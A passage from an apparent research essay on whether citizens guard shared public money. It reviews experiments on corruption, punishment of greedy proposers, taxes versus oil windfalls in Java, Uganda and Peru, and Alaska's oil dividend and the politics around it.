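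The idea would also explain why the same students hardly ever paid more tax than the rules required: the average payment was 8.08 tokens. At typical levels of corruption, the group would have earned slightly more if everyone had paid a ninth token, but each member would have given up about 17 points of business income for a net gain of about 2. Ordinary concern for others could produce the same pattern, though, because an extra token of tax takes more from the payer, relative to what the others gain, than a civic task does.

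If leverage is the right explanation, it limits the argument from diluted stakes, because dividing a benefit among more people need not change what everyone gains if everyone helps. In the cooperative, however, one resident could read the invoices for all 500, and the other 499 would waste an evening by reading them too. It is more natural to ask what would happen if everyone did their part when the work can be divided into small equal pieces, as it was in this experiment.

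The groups also kept the same members, and everyone learned the total number of civic tasks after each round, so a student could hope that her effort would encourage the others to keep going. Residents of a housing block have similar reasons to cooperate, but users of a national service have much weaker ones because they never learn what most of the others did.

### Smiley faces

In the versions with approval, each student belonged to a fixed "social circle" of four within the group of 12. Students could see how many civic tasks the other three in their circle had done and send any of them a smiley face, which cost nothing and earned the recipient nothing. Civic tasks rose by about 40 per cent, from 1.4 to 2.0 per person, and the average loss from corruption fell from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent. The share of students who averaged one civic task or fewer fell from 36 to 21 per cent.

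The overall effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depended on the wording. Civic tasks rose by 55 per cent with neutral wording and by 27 per cent (p = 0.088) with political wording, which is closer to the situations people care about. Approval added only about 8 points a round to earnings, because the students had already prevented most of the loss without it.

Members of a circle gave more smileys to those who did more civic tasks. For each additional smiley a student received, she did about 0.2 more civic tasks in the next round. This may partly reflect habit, since a student who always does many civic tasks will always receive many smileys. More tellingly, students did more civic tasks when members of their own circle had done more in the previous round, but fewer when the other eight members of the group, whom they couldn't see, had done more. They seem to have kept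 up with their own circle and free-ridden on the rest of the group.

Olson expected something like this when he argued that esteem can sustain a large group made up of small ones. For the cooperative, it suggests letting the residents of each staircase see which of their neighbours has checked a share of the accounts. The smileys might not be necessary. Groups without approval learned only the total number of civic tasks, while the approval versions let people both see what three others had done and applaud it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of seeing and applauding.

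### When the agent is a person

A formula, rather than a corrupt person, removed the money from these groups, so no official enjoyed it, concealed it or took less for fear of being caught. Kamei and colleagues point out that an official who visibly profited might outrage people into more civic effort, or leave them resigned to corruption. Their experiment also has no separate monitoring and sanctioning steps, because solving a puzzle reduces corruption without anyone being caught or punished.

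Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, studied punishment of a real person. They adapted the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money and a responder can accept the division or reject it, leaving both with nothing. In their version, 256 Finnish students played in fixed groups of one proposer and three responders. In each of 20 rounds, the proposer had 100 points to divide. She could keep up to 70, and the responders shared the rest equally.

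From the third round, each responder could pay up to 10 points into a common pot. The more the pot held, the more likely the proposer was to lose everything she had kept that round. Responders received none of the points she lost and got no refund of what they had paid. Their only possible gain was a better offer in later rounds, which would benefit all three whether or not they had paid, so each could free-ride on the others' punishment.

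Gordon and Puurtinen varied how much a punisher depended on contributions from other responders. In the easy condition, a small pot that one responder could fund alone gave punishment a good chance of success. In the medium condition, the chance rose steadily with the size of the pot. In the hard condition, punishment was likely to work only if all three responders paid nearly the maximum. Other groups had no pot.

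| Condition | Groups | Points the proposer kept for herself | Average payment by responders who paid | Successful punishments per group | Responder's final earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 16 | 48.8 | none | none | 16.6 |
| Hard | 16 | 47.6 | 8.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 |
| Medium | 12 | 37.4 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 18.6 |
| Easy | 20 | 34.2 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 19.9 |

In groups where punishment needed everyone's help, proposers kept almost as much as proposers who couldn't be punished. Responders still paid into the pot in 27 per cent of their decisions, about as often as responders in the other conditions, and paid in more when they did. But across the 16 groups, they succeeded in punishing the proposer only five times, and they ended up with slightly less than responders who had no power to punish.

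Responders in the hard condition received worse offers and so had more reason to punish, which makes the similar rates of attempted punishment misleading. When a proposer made one of the stingiest offers, leaving the three responders 30 to 40 points between them, responders tried to punish her 54 per cent of the time in the easy condition and 40 per cent in the hard one. So people became more tolerant of greed when punishing it required others to join in, but many still tried to punish it.

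Proposers became more generous as soon as they learned about the pot, before anybody had used it. In the third round they gave away 67 points in the easy condition and 49 where punishment was impossible. After that, losing their points in one round made no clear difference to what they offered in the next. The threat of punishment seems to have affected them more than punishment itself. An agent who knows the beneficiaries can easily punish her may behave well even if they seldom do, so a low rate of complaints isn't proof of weak oversight.

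The results for the middle of the range are less certain. In direct comparisons, only the difference in offers between the easy and impossible conditions was clearly significant. In the easy condition, a single indignant responder was enough. Gordon and Puurtinen acknowledge that a petition or a picket line needs many participants, whereas their game set no minimum number. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of sharing, because every group had three responders who received equal shares and only the effectiveness of their payments changed.

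### People who gain from the favouritism

In both of these experiments, everyone who could restrain the agent had lost from the misuse. In *When Do Citizens Take Costly Action Against Government Corruption?* (2017), the political scientist O. Fiona Yap reports experiments that included people who had gained from misuse. The experiments had 187 participants in Australia, 104 in Singapore and 200 in the United States.

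Each participant belonged to one of six groups and watched a video of an official distributing vouchers among them. The official was supposed to share the vouchers equally and hold a lottery for any left over. Instead, he favoured one group at the expense of others. Two groups ended up with three vouchers per person, two received the four they should have had, one had five because it had won the lottery fairly, and the favoured group had seven. In Australia and the United States, each voucher stood for a three-month delay to a cut in student subsidies. In Singapore, it stood for an interview with a desirable employer.

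Participants could then demand a government review of the official's conduct, which would go ahead only if enough others demanded it too. Yap randomly varied what people could gain or lose. Some people learned that a demand would cost them a voucher. Some could win three vouchers if the review took place, and others could lose three if it didn't. The table shows what share of each group demanded a review.

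| Participant's position | Australia | Singapore | United States | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost from the favouritism | 72% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| Unaffected | 69% | 60% | 55% | 62% |
| Won the lottery fairly | 48% | 63% | 59% | 56% |
| Gained from the favouritism | 44% | 33% | 55% | 47% |

Overall, people who gained were 22 percentage points less likely to challenge the official than people who lost, which is consistent with the idea that sharing the proceeds of misuse weakens oversight. The pattern was clear in Australia and Singapore, although only 18 Singaporean participants were in the favoured group. The differences in the United States were not significant. Even so, nearly half of those who gained asked for a review that could expose the source of their gain.

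Participants unaffected by the favouritism were almost as likely to demand a review as those it had harmed, and the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. Evidently, people can object without having lost anything themselves. But 92 of the 195 participants who did not demand a review explained that they had suffered no loss, so having no stake did matter to some.

Participants who learned that about half of the others were likely to demand a review also had roughly twice the odds of demanding one themselves, after Yap controlled for other differences between participants. In the British experiment, by contrast, the efforts of unseen group members had discouraged people. The results probably differ because a civic task accomplishes less when others have already done many, whereas a demand for a review is pointless until enough others have joined in. Yap compares demanding a review to a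 stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them could catch a hare alone.

The costs and penalties, however, had no detectable effect. Participants could not redeem the vouchers, so they paid nothing, and the result is not good evidence that citizens don't mind paying for oversight. Also, 69 of those who did not demand a review said they were afraid of losing more vouchers, which suggests that they did mind.

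The lottery winners' behaviour makes the main result harder to interpret. They had not benefited from the official's favouritism, yet they demanded a review less often than the people who had lost, and the 9-point gap between them and the favoured group could be due to chance. Some of the favoured participants may have avoided demanding a review to protect what the official had given them. Others may have had plenty of vouchers and seen no reason to complain.

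## Taxes and windfalls: whether citizens guard money they did not pay in

The British students who gave up income to curb corruption were protecting money they had paid in themselves. Many governments, however, are funded largely by money their citizens did not pay in, such as oil royalties, foreign aid or, for local councils, grants from the national treasury. Researchers call such revenue a windfall, and a state that depends on it a rentier state. Many of them believe citizens guard windfalls less carefully than taxes, so a government with plenty of oil can waste or steal more before anyone objects.

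Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, writes that this belief, the rentier state hypothesis, has become almost a truism in political science. She quotes Samuel Huntington, who wrote that the lower taxes are, "the less reason for the public to demand representation". If he was right, citizens treat oil money the way the cooperative's residents might treat a city grant. Because much of what governments share out is windfall revenue, people might then blame sharing for neglect that comes from the source of the money.

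### Why comparing countries doesn't settle it

Countries that rely on taxes tend to have better governments. *Accountability and taxation* (Sjursen, 2023) cites an analysis of 29 studies that found less democracy where there was more oil, and a comparison of 188 countries that found more democracy where governments relied more on taxes.

But bad government could also cause low taxes, since a state too weak or corrupt to collect them has to rely on other revenue. Researchers who followed countries over long periods have argued that natural resources do not cause authoritarian rule, and others have pointed out that an oil boom can lead people to expect and demand more. Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Public Resources and Accountability*, report that findings conflict and that more and more researchers suspect the correlations are spurious or hold only under certain conditions.

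Comparisons within a single country avoid some of these problems. Two studies of local governments, one in Colombia and one in Brazil, found that additional tax revenue improved public services much more than additional windfall revenue did. In Brazil, the windfalls brought no improvement. This is better evidence that the source of the money matters, but it doesn't show that citizens are the reason. A windfall may attract dishonest candidates, or pay for favours that keep an incumbent in office. Citizens may also care just as much about stolen oil money but know less about it, because they can learn something about how much the government has to spend from their tax bills. Researchers have to observe citizens directly to find out whether they are less willing to guard a windfall.

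### A tax of 4,000 rupiah

Paler ran an experiment on this in Blora, a poor farming district in Central Java that has oil and gas. In the three months before the 2010 election for district head, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages. They paid each participant a small sum, about half a day's wage for a farm labourer. People in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, or about a dollar, and kept it. People in the tax group received 14,000, and the canvasser then took 4,000 back as a simulated tax.

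The canvasser next laid out 10,000 rupiah on a board to represent the district's income per person. For the tax group, this included the 4,000 they had just paid. For the windfall group, the canvasser explained that 8,000 of it came from the central government, oil and similar sources. Both groups had the same amount in their pockets and saw a budget of the same size, so the tax group did not learn more about how much the district had to spend.

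Half of each group then learned how the district had spent its money in 2008, while the other half heard unrelated statistics about Blora. Participants had guessed that about 55 per cent of the money went on services and programmes for citizens, but the true figure was about 30 per cent.

Finally, participants could return a postcard saying either that they were satisfied with the district government or that they wanted it to do a better job. They had 24 hours to take it to a mailbox, about ten minutes' walk away on average, and they knew that the candidates would hear the results. Paler measures sanctioning as the share of participants who asked the government to do better minus the share who said they were satisfied. People who did not return the card count as zero.

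| Outcome | Windfall, no spending information | Tax, no spending information | Windfall, with information | Tax, with information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn more about the budget | 73% | 77% (p = 0.065) | 79% | 85% (p = 0.017) |
| Returned the postcard | 77% | 78% (p = 0.633) | 80% | 79% (p = 0.528) |
| Net sanctioning | 71% | 77% (p = 0.041) | 78% | 75% (p = 0.253) |

Overall, 81 per cent of the tax group and 76 per cent of the windfall group said they wanted to learn more about how the district spent its budget. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is about half as large as the difference between people who had finished primary school and those who had not. But expressing interest took no effort, and the tax group was no more likely to return the postcard or to say that they would contact an official, talk to the media or join a demonstration.

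Among people without spending information, the tax group scored 6 points higher on sanctioning, but only about one of those points came from additional postcards. Most of the gap arises because Paler's measure counts a switch from a satisfied card to a critical one twice. The figures imply that about 3 per cent of the windfall group sent a satisfied card, compared with less than about 1 per cent of the tax group. So the tax seems to have changed what a few people wrote on their postcards rather than how many people sent one.

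Among people who had seen the spending figures, the gap in sanctioning disappeared, because the windfall group became as critical as the tax group already was. In both groups, the information raised the share who thought their leaders were doing worse than expected, from 34 per cent to nearly 80. Once people knew about the waste, they were evidently no more forgiving of wasted oil money than of wasted taxes. The gap in willingness to monitor remained, however. Alvarado and colleagues write that the information removed this gap too, but in Paler's dissertation it was 6 points with the information and 4 without.

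Her experiment also suggests why the tax had an effect. After the exercise, the tax group thought taxpayers in Blora supplied 38 per cent of the district's income, while the windfall group put the share at 10 per cent. When Paler asked whether the budget money belonged to the citizens or to the government, 80 per cent of the tax group said the citizens, against 77 per cent of the windfall group. The tax group was also more likely to consider the budget relevant to daily life, but it was no angrier with the government and felt no more powerful.

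People in the tax group also did not behave as if the payment had hurt. Paler offered participants a choice between a certain sum and a gamble for 4,000 rupiah. People who feel they have just lost 4,000 rupiah should be more willing to gamble to win it back, but the two groups were equally cautious. Paler concluded that people responded to the idea that citizens fund the budget, not to the loss itself. But the tax group both made the payment and heard about the share of the budget that came from taxes, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

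The comparison probably understates the effect of never paying tax. About 93 per cent of participants' households had paid some tax in the previous year, usually on property or street lighting, so the people in the windfall group were mostly taxpayers whom a canvasser had just reminded of the oil.

Paler published a version of the study as *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). In 2022, Loomas and colleagues re-ran the published analysis with her data and code. According to a replication database's entry on Paler's article, they reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately, and could not reproduce the eighth. The approximate matches are not worrying, because Paler's method of calculating p-values uses random draws and gives slightly different answers each time. But a re-run only checks the calculations and cannot show whether another district would react in the same way.

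### Why a tax might make theft feel worse

The gamble in Blora was meant to detect loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, built a theory of punishment on this tendency. In her model, people judge how well they are doing against their income before tax. Anything the government provides out of oil money is therefore a gain, whereas a taxpayer starts below that income and needs good public services just to get back to the same level.

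Suppose an official has a budget of 100 per citizen and delivers services worth 60, and people feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. If the 100 came from oil, a citizen gains 60 when she could have gained 100, so the missing 40 lowers her satisfaction by 40 units. If the 100 came from her taxes, she loses 40 when she could have broken even. Because losses count double, the same missing 40 now lowers her satisfaction by 80 units.

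Martin assumes that a citizen punishes an official when the satisfaction of doing so exceeds the cost, and that the satisfaction grows with how much she has lost because of the official. If she acts only when she has lost more than 50 units, she will tolerate an official who delivers half of the oil money but punish one who delivers less than three quarters of her taxes.

The citizen in this model protests because she finds it satisfying, not because she expects to change anything, so she has no reason to leave the job to somebody else. In the cooperative, a resident with this motive would weigh the 20 euros the manager took from her rather than the 6 euros she could hope to save by checking the invoices. This removes only part of the free-rider problem, because her 20 euros are still just a five-hundredth of what he stole. If the same theft were spread over 5,000 households, she would lose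 only 2 euros and have less reason to protest.

Martin tested the theory with games in Uganda. One player, the Leader, decided how to divide a fund between herself and another player, the Citizen, who could then pay to punish her. In some games the fund was a windfall, and in others the Citizen had received the money and then lost it to a tax. The tax made Citizens 12 or 13 per cent more willing to punish (the paper gives both figures), and it made those with the most experience of paying taxes in real life 30 per cent more willing. The players met only once, so a Citizen could not punish in the hope of better treatment later.

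The higher figure for experienced taxpayers could mean that people learn to demand more by paying real taxes. But nobody assigned the tax bills at random, so people who pay a lot of tax in Uganda may differ from their neighbours in other ways.

Martin also points to events outside the laboratory. In 2012, investigators found that almost $20 million of foreign aid had vanished from accounts in the office of Uganda's prime minister. Donors cut $300 million in payments, nearly 7 per cent of the government's budget, and newspapers covered the scandal heavily, yet she found no reports of protests. In the same year, the town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from a market where vendors paid fees. The vendors dumped buckets of rubbish in front of City Hall and complained that the council was misspending their taxes. Collection soon resumed.

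Taxes were not the only difference between the two cases. The vendors could see and smell the problem, and it was driving away their customers. The missing aid money belonged to a whole country, and no Ugandan could have said what she personally had lost. Each person's small share in the aid money would explain the difference just as well as loss aversion.

### Money that people have earned and held

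Taxpayers have usually worked for their money, but nobody in the Ugandan games had. Sjursen ran an online experiment to test whether this matters, pairing each leader with one citizen. Both worked for five minutes sorting pictures, and the leader then controlled a fund of $2. The leader could keep any part of it or invest it in a common pool. The pool grew by half, and the two players shared it equally.

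A leader who invested the whole $2 fund left herself and the citizen with $1.50 each, while one who invested nothing kept the $2. For each amount the leader might invest, the citizen decided in advance whether to pay 5 cents to take 50 cents from her. The fine exactly canceled what a leader gained by investing nothing instead of everything. Sjursen measured willingness to punish by the largest investment that a citizen would still punish.

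The fund came from a different source in each of four versions of the game.

| Version | What each player received | Where the $2 fund came from |
|---|---|---|
| Neither earned nor taxed | $1 for working | A windfall paid straight into the fund |
| Earned, not taxed | $1 for working | The players' work, paid straight into the fund |
| Taxed, not earned | $1 for working and a $1 windfall | A 50% tax on both players |
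| Earned and taxed | $2 for working | A 50% tax on both players |

Every player had $1 left after tax, and the two had always contributed equally, so the fair thing for a leader to do was the same in all four versions. Citizens who had earned the money and then paid it in tax were 0.19 standard deviations more willing to punish than citizens whose fund was a pure windfall. This is a small effect. If attitudes followed a bell curve, the average taxpayer would be more willing to punish than about 58 per cent of those in the windfall version.

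Neither earning the money nor taxing it had a significant effect on its own. Sjursen concluded that citizens demand more only when both conditions hold. But both estimates were in the expected direction, so each condition may have a separate effect that was too small for her experiment to detect. In Martin's games, taxing money had an effect even when nobody had earned it.

In Sjursen (2018), an earlier version also called *Accountability and taxation*, citizens who had earned the money and paid it in tax said they would be more upset if the leader invested less than they thought fair. Leaders invested more when the players' work had produced the fund, whether or not it was collected as tax. An agent may therefore feel more obliged to look after money that someone worked for, which would make punishment less necessary.

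If holding the money first matters, the way a government collects taxes could affect how closely people watch it. Sjursen suggests that people who receive their full wages and pay the tax later will demand more than people whose employers deduct it first. This is an extrapolation, because her experiment compares taxes with windfalls, not two ways of paying tax.

### Whose oil is it?

De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Owning It* that a sense of ownership comes before loss aversion, because people can't feel the loss of something they never thought was theirs. Someone can therefore resent the theft of money she never held if she believes it belonged to her. A citizen who regards the budget as her own expects to benefit from it, so she is more dissatisfied when officials misuse it and gets more satisfaction from punishing them.

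A country's citizens have an equal legal claim to its revenue, but some think that public money belongs to whoever is in office. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's reserves "my oil". If many people believe him, they have little reason to object to how he spends the proceeds.

On this theory, taxes are only one way to make people feel like owners. De la Cuesta and colleagues tested this with laboratory games in Uganda, in which a leader allocated money to a group fund and a citizen could pay to punish her. Citizens who saw a short prompt identifying part of the fund as theirs punished low allocations more. Similar prompts made people demand about as much from a leader who controlled oil or aid money as from one who controlled taxes. In separate games in Ghana, the researchers had measured how strongly people felt that the fund was theirs, and those who felt it more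 strongly also punished more. This is weaker evidence, since naturally assertive people might both claim the money and punish leaders.

These results would be encouraging for countries with oil, because persuading people that the oil is theirs is cheaper than building a tax system. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment within a nationally representative survey in Uganda. Their abstract presents it as confirming the theory, but Alvarado and colleagues describe the results less favourably. The messages strengthened people's sense of ownership but had no significant effect on behaviour in the sample as a whole. Behaviour changed only among people who felt they had little political influence. That effect may be real, but a subgroup result is less convincing when the full sample shows no significant effect.

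### Saying and doing

Alvarado and colleagues tested the idea in rural Peru, in districts that receive a share of mining royalties. They told some people that their local budget came from taxes and others that it came from mining, and they tried to strengthen some people's feeling that the money was theirs. They gave everyone the same figure for the size of the budget.

The sense of ownership was hard to change. The researchers' message strengthened it only slightly, only for taxes, and only among people who reported paying at least two kinds of tax. A reminder that public money is "yours" may have little effect on people who don't think of themselves as taxpayers, and a poor rural district has many of them.

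Where the message did work, more people said they intended to monitor their local government, but they were no more likely to do anything that took effort, such as participating in politics or sanctioning officials. Paler found much the same in Java, where the tax increased people's interest in the budget but not the number of postcards. In an earlier survey experiment in Ghana and Uganda, which Sjursen describes, telling people about taxes also had no effect on participation. That was a weak test, because the respondents had not paid anything, even in play.

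Paler argues that the gap arose because the tax made restraining the government seem more worthwhile, but not by enough to outweigh the cost of acting. One result from Blora supports this explanation. Among people who had seen the spending figures, the postcard return rate fell more steeply with distance to the mailbox in the windfall group than in the tax group (p = 0.052), so the tax group was apparently willing to walk further. But the pattern appeared only among the informed half, and such results can arise by chance when researchers examine many subgroups.

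Politeness could instead explain the rise in stated intentions. A canvasser who has just collected someone's tax and talked about the public budget has made it fairly obvious how a good citizen would answer. If a few more people gave that answer just to be polite, they would have no reason to walk to the mailbox afterwards. Neither Paler nor Alvarado and colleagues can rule this out, because stated intentions are the only outcome that clearly rose in both studies.

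The laboratory games are an exception, because citizens in them paid real money to punish. But they paid very little, like the British students who did civic tasks. Each leader in Sjursen's experiment had only one citizen, who could not hope that somebody else would pay. Sjursen chose this design so that other people's behaviour would not affect the citizen's decision. It clearly measures how much people want to punish, but it leaves out free-riding.

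In the Peruvian experiment, some participants sent their mayor a personal message. Those who had heard that the budget came from taxes were more likely to ask for a private benefit than those who had heard that it came from mining, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people who think they have paid for something want something for themselves in return. The result needs confirmation, because it covers only the people who chose to write, and they may have differed between the two groups. Still, granting favours to everyone who writes in does not improve a mayor's management of the shared budget, and it gives the people he favours a reason not to challenge him.

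### Tax collectors at the neighbour's door

The best evidence that taxes lead people to take action that requires effort comes from a field experiment that Weigel published in 2020 on the Democratic Republic of Congo. He randomly varied which neighbourhoods the government visited to register property and collect a tax on it. Sjursen reports that people in the taxed neighbourhoods attended more town hall meetings and submitted more evaluations of the government. Both take much more effort than saying that one would like to know more about the budget.

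But loss aversion and ownership can't easily explain the higher participation. According to Sjursen's earlier paper, people in the taxed neighbourhoods who evaded the tax also participated more than people in neighbourhoods without a collection campaign, though they had lost no money and contributed nothing to the budget. Weigel's explanation is that the campaign signalled state capacity. A government that can send collectors to every house can probably do other things too, and will have money to do them, so it becomes worth going to a meeting to influence how it spends that money.

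In the terms used for the cooperative, the tax raised L, what people thought was at stake, or p, the difference they thought their own participation could make. It could do this without changing how they felt about the money. The evaders may have had other motives too. Some might have expected the collectors to come back, and others may have gone to the meetings because their neighbours were going.

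Weigel's explanation could also account for the disappointing results elsewhere. Paler showed both of her groups a budget of the same size, and Alvarado and colleagues gave everyone the same figure, to separate people's feelings about taxes from what they might infer about the government from being taxed. Neither study found an increase in costly action. In Congo, where the tax was real and could change what people believed about the government, participation rose. This is only a conjecture, because the three places differ in so many ways. But if it is correct, citizens might demand more of an oil-rich government simply because they could see that it had money and was able to use it.

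### The money stays shared

None of these studies varied how the benefit was divided. In Blora, the district budget served the same population whether taxes or oil had paid for it. In Sjursen's game, the two players split the common pool equally in every version. The experiments therefore show whether people discount a loss because of where the money came from, but not whether they would guard a fund more closely if each had a separate claim to part of it, or less closely if more people shared it.

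That discount appears to be modest. The cooperative example assumed that residents would ignore half of what a stolen grant cost them because they saw it as partly the city's loss. Paler didn't measure how much of a loss people ignore, but 77 per cent of her windfall group said that the budget belonged to the citizens, about as many wanted to know more about how the district spent it, and nearly four in five returned the postcard. These figures suggest that most of the group saw oil money as their concern. They are weak evidence about ordinary life in Blora, though, because a canvasser's visit and a short walk to a mailbox made it unusually easy to take part.

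Information looks at least as promising as a tax for strengthening oversight of a windfall. Learning how the district spent its money raised the windfall group's willingness to monitor and its net sanctioning by 7 points each. Among people who did not have this information, the simulated tax raised them by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Neither the information nor the tax led people to send in significantly more postcards.

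The ownership prompt in the Ugandan games comes closest to testing separate claims, because it described part of the group fund as the citizen's own. But she could not withdraw her part, and the leader still decided what happened to it. A government that pays each resident an equal dividend from its oil revenue goes further, since everyone then knows how much they should have received.

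## Payments to each person: Alaska's oil dividend and village aid

Alaska has paid its residents equal shares of its oil wealth every year since 1982. If people neglect common money because nobody is entitled to a definite part of it, a yearly payment to each person should make them more watchful. In the same way, Javanese labourers seem to have guarded the wages that officials owed them personally. Alaskans defend their payment, but there is much less evidence that it makes them watch how the state uses the rest of its money.

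### How the dividend works

The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created by constitutional amendment in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties must go into the fund, which invests them. Fortune (2025) put the fund's value at $83 billion. The legislature may spend its earnings but not its principal.

State law contains a formula for the dividend. It adds up the fund's net income over the past five financial years, takes 21 per cent of the total and assigns half of that to dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive

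0.5 × 0.21 × $20 billion ÷ 600,000 = $3,500.

Applicants must have been residents for a whole calendar year and intend to stay, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). Children receive the same amount as adults, and income does not affect the payment. A felony sentence or imprisonment for a felony can disqualify someone for the year, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026). More than 600,000 people receive the payment. Fortune reported that some spend it on new tyres or a winter holiday, but others depend on it because groceries and fuel can be so expensive in Alaska.

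### The cut of 2016

Until 2016, residents could expect roughly the dividend set by the formula. That year, with the state short of money after a fall in oil prices, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of what the legislature had approved for dividends, and the legislature did not override him. Each resident received $1,022, about half the expected amount, according to the Anchorage Daily News report *Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's veto of half of Permanent Fund dividend*. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

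State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They claimed that the law required the fund to make nearly $1.4 billion available for dividends, Bohrer (2017) reports in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*. The constitution sends the fund's income to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend law provided otherwise, so the money should have gone to residents automatically, without an annual appropriation for the governor to veto.

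The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), relying on the constitution's plain meaning and on what the amendment's framers and voters had intended (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). The legislature therefore has to weigh the dividend against spending on schools and roads every year. The formula is still in statute, but residents can't enforce it. Since 2017, the legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

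Dividing money into equal payments makes a theft or a cut easy to see, but people can still free-ride on one another's efforts to reverse it. Everybody in Alaska could see the cut to the dividend on a bank statement, so monitoring took no effort. But an Alaskan who got the dividend restored would have restored it for everyone, whereas a Javanese labourer who demanded his wages could recover them for himself. Suppose an evening of campaigning raised the chance of recovering each person's missing $1,022 by one in 100,000. The campaigner would gain about a cent on average, while 600,000 residents together would gain about $6,000.

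### Defending the payment

Voting costs less than a lawsuit, and Alaskans have used their votes to protect the dividend. In an advisory referendum in 1999, about 83 per cent of voters opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on state government. Supporters of the plan wanted to close a budget gap, but most voters evidently did not want to use the earnings that paid for their dividends.

Walker's term ended in 2018. The Republican Mike Dunleavy won the election after promising to follow the formula again and to pay residents what they had lost since 2016. Walker had withdrawn less than three weeks before the vote, after his lieutenant governor resigned. Crime was another major issue, and the Democrat whom Dunleavy defeated had also promised to protect the dividend. The campaign shows that politicians expected voters to care about the payment, but the result is a poor measure of how much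 the payment affected the vote.

The amounts since then also suggest limits to what voters can protect.

| Year | Payment per person | Included in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | |
| 2017 | $1,100 | |
| 2018 | $1,600 | |
| 2019 | $1,606 | |
| 2020 | $992 | |
| 2021 | $1,114 | |
| 2022 | $3,284 | About $650 of energy relief |
| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | An energy rebate |
| 2025 | $1,000 | |
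| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 of energy relief |

Dunleavy's budget for 2025 proposed a dividend of roughly $3,900, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. In 2026 the state paid $1,200, which included a basic dividend of $1,000. Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, explains that the other $200 came from extra revenue after war in Iran raised oil prices.

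Even so, the dividend survived when the state badly needed money. The 2025 payment of $1,000 per person was expected to cost $685.3 million, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Only the education and health departments cost more, at $1.4 billion and $1.1 billion.

According to the same report, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. Payments averaged $2,062 in the election years of 2022, 2024 and 2026, and $1,142 in 2021, 2023 and 2025. One would expect this pattern if legislators feared voters who watch the payment. But the payment in 2020, also an election year, was the lowest of the decade so far. Unusually high oil revenue also helped pay for the larger dividends in all three later election years, so a few years of data can't separate the effect of oil prices from that of legislators' fear of voters.

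### Watching the rest of the budget

A resident can care about her dividend without caring how the state spends the rest of its money. The formula tied her payment to the fund's earnings, so she had a reason to watch the people who invested the fund, but her payment stayed the same if the highways department wasted $1 million.

The connection has become closer since 2018, when the legislature began drawing on the fund's earnings every year to pay for public services. The fund now pays for between half and 60 per cent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire, so services and dividends compete for the same money. In principle, this gives every resident a reason to object to waste, but a very small one. A $1,000 dividend cost $685.3 million in 2025, so another $1 million would add about $1.46 to each payment. Someone who spent a week exposing $1 million of waste would gain that much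 only if the legislature put all the savings into dividends.

The idea that the dividend makes Alaskans better monitors of their government therefore has weak theoretical support and little evidence. Research on the dividend has concentrated on employment, poverty and how households use the money. Comparing Alaska before and after the first payment in 1982 would not settle the question, because the state abolished its personal income tax in 1980. If taxes make people demand more of their government, ending the income tax could have cancelled any improvement in monitoring from the dividend.

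Turnout is also a doubtful measure of oversight. People might vote in larger numbers to protect their dividend without ever looking at a highway contract. Surveys in which Alaskans say they value the fund have the same problem. The size of the state budget doesn't reveal much either, because low spending could mean that voters have stopped waste or that they would rather have cash than schools. Better evidence would come from cases of waste that left the dividend untouched. A researcher could see whether people with more at stake in the dividend were more likely to complain in those cases.

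Some Alaskans object when the state neglects services. In 2019 Governor Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including about $130 million for the state university, while pressing for larger dividends. Tens of thousands of people signed a petition to recall him, but the campaign never gathered enough signatures to force a vote, and he won a second term in 2022. The petition is some evidence that people who receive a dividend still care about other things the state does. But its supporters could see what they were about to lose, so it is little evidence of whether they would have noticed a padded contract.

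### Paying citizens and taxing them

Alaska's dividend has inspired proposals for countries where officials waste or steal oil money. In 2011 the economist Shantayanan Devarajan and colleagues proposed that governments distribute oil revenue directly to citizens and then tax them to pay for public services. Todd Moss and colleagues at the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, proposed a similar scheme called "oil to cash". The government would pay everyone regularly, disclose how it calculated the payments, and tax them like other income.

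A hypothetical country has 10 million adults and earns $2 billion a year from oil. At present, all of it goes to the treasury, and few citizens know how much there is. Under the proposal, the government announces the total and pays each adult $200. It then collects $120 from each of them in tax, which leaves each adult $80 and gives the government $1.2 billion for schools, clinics and roads.

If a minister steals $60 million of the tax money, each adult loses $6, the same as if he had stolen it directly from the oil account. Each adult's stake is no larger than before, so a selfish citizen has no more reason to investigate him.

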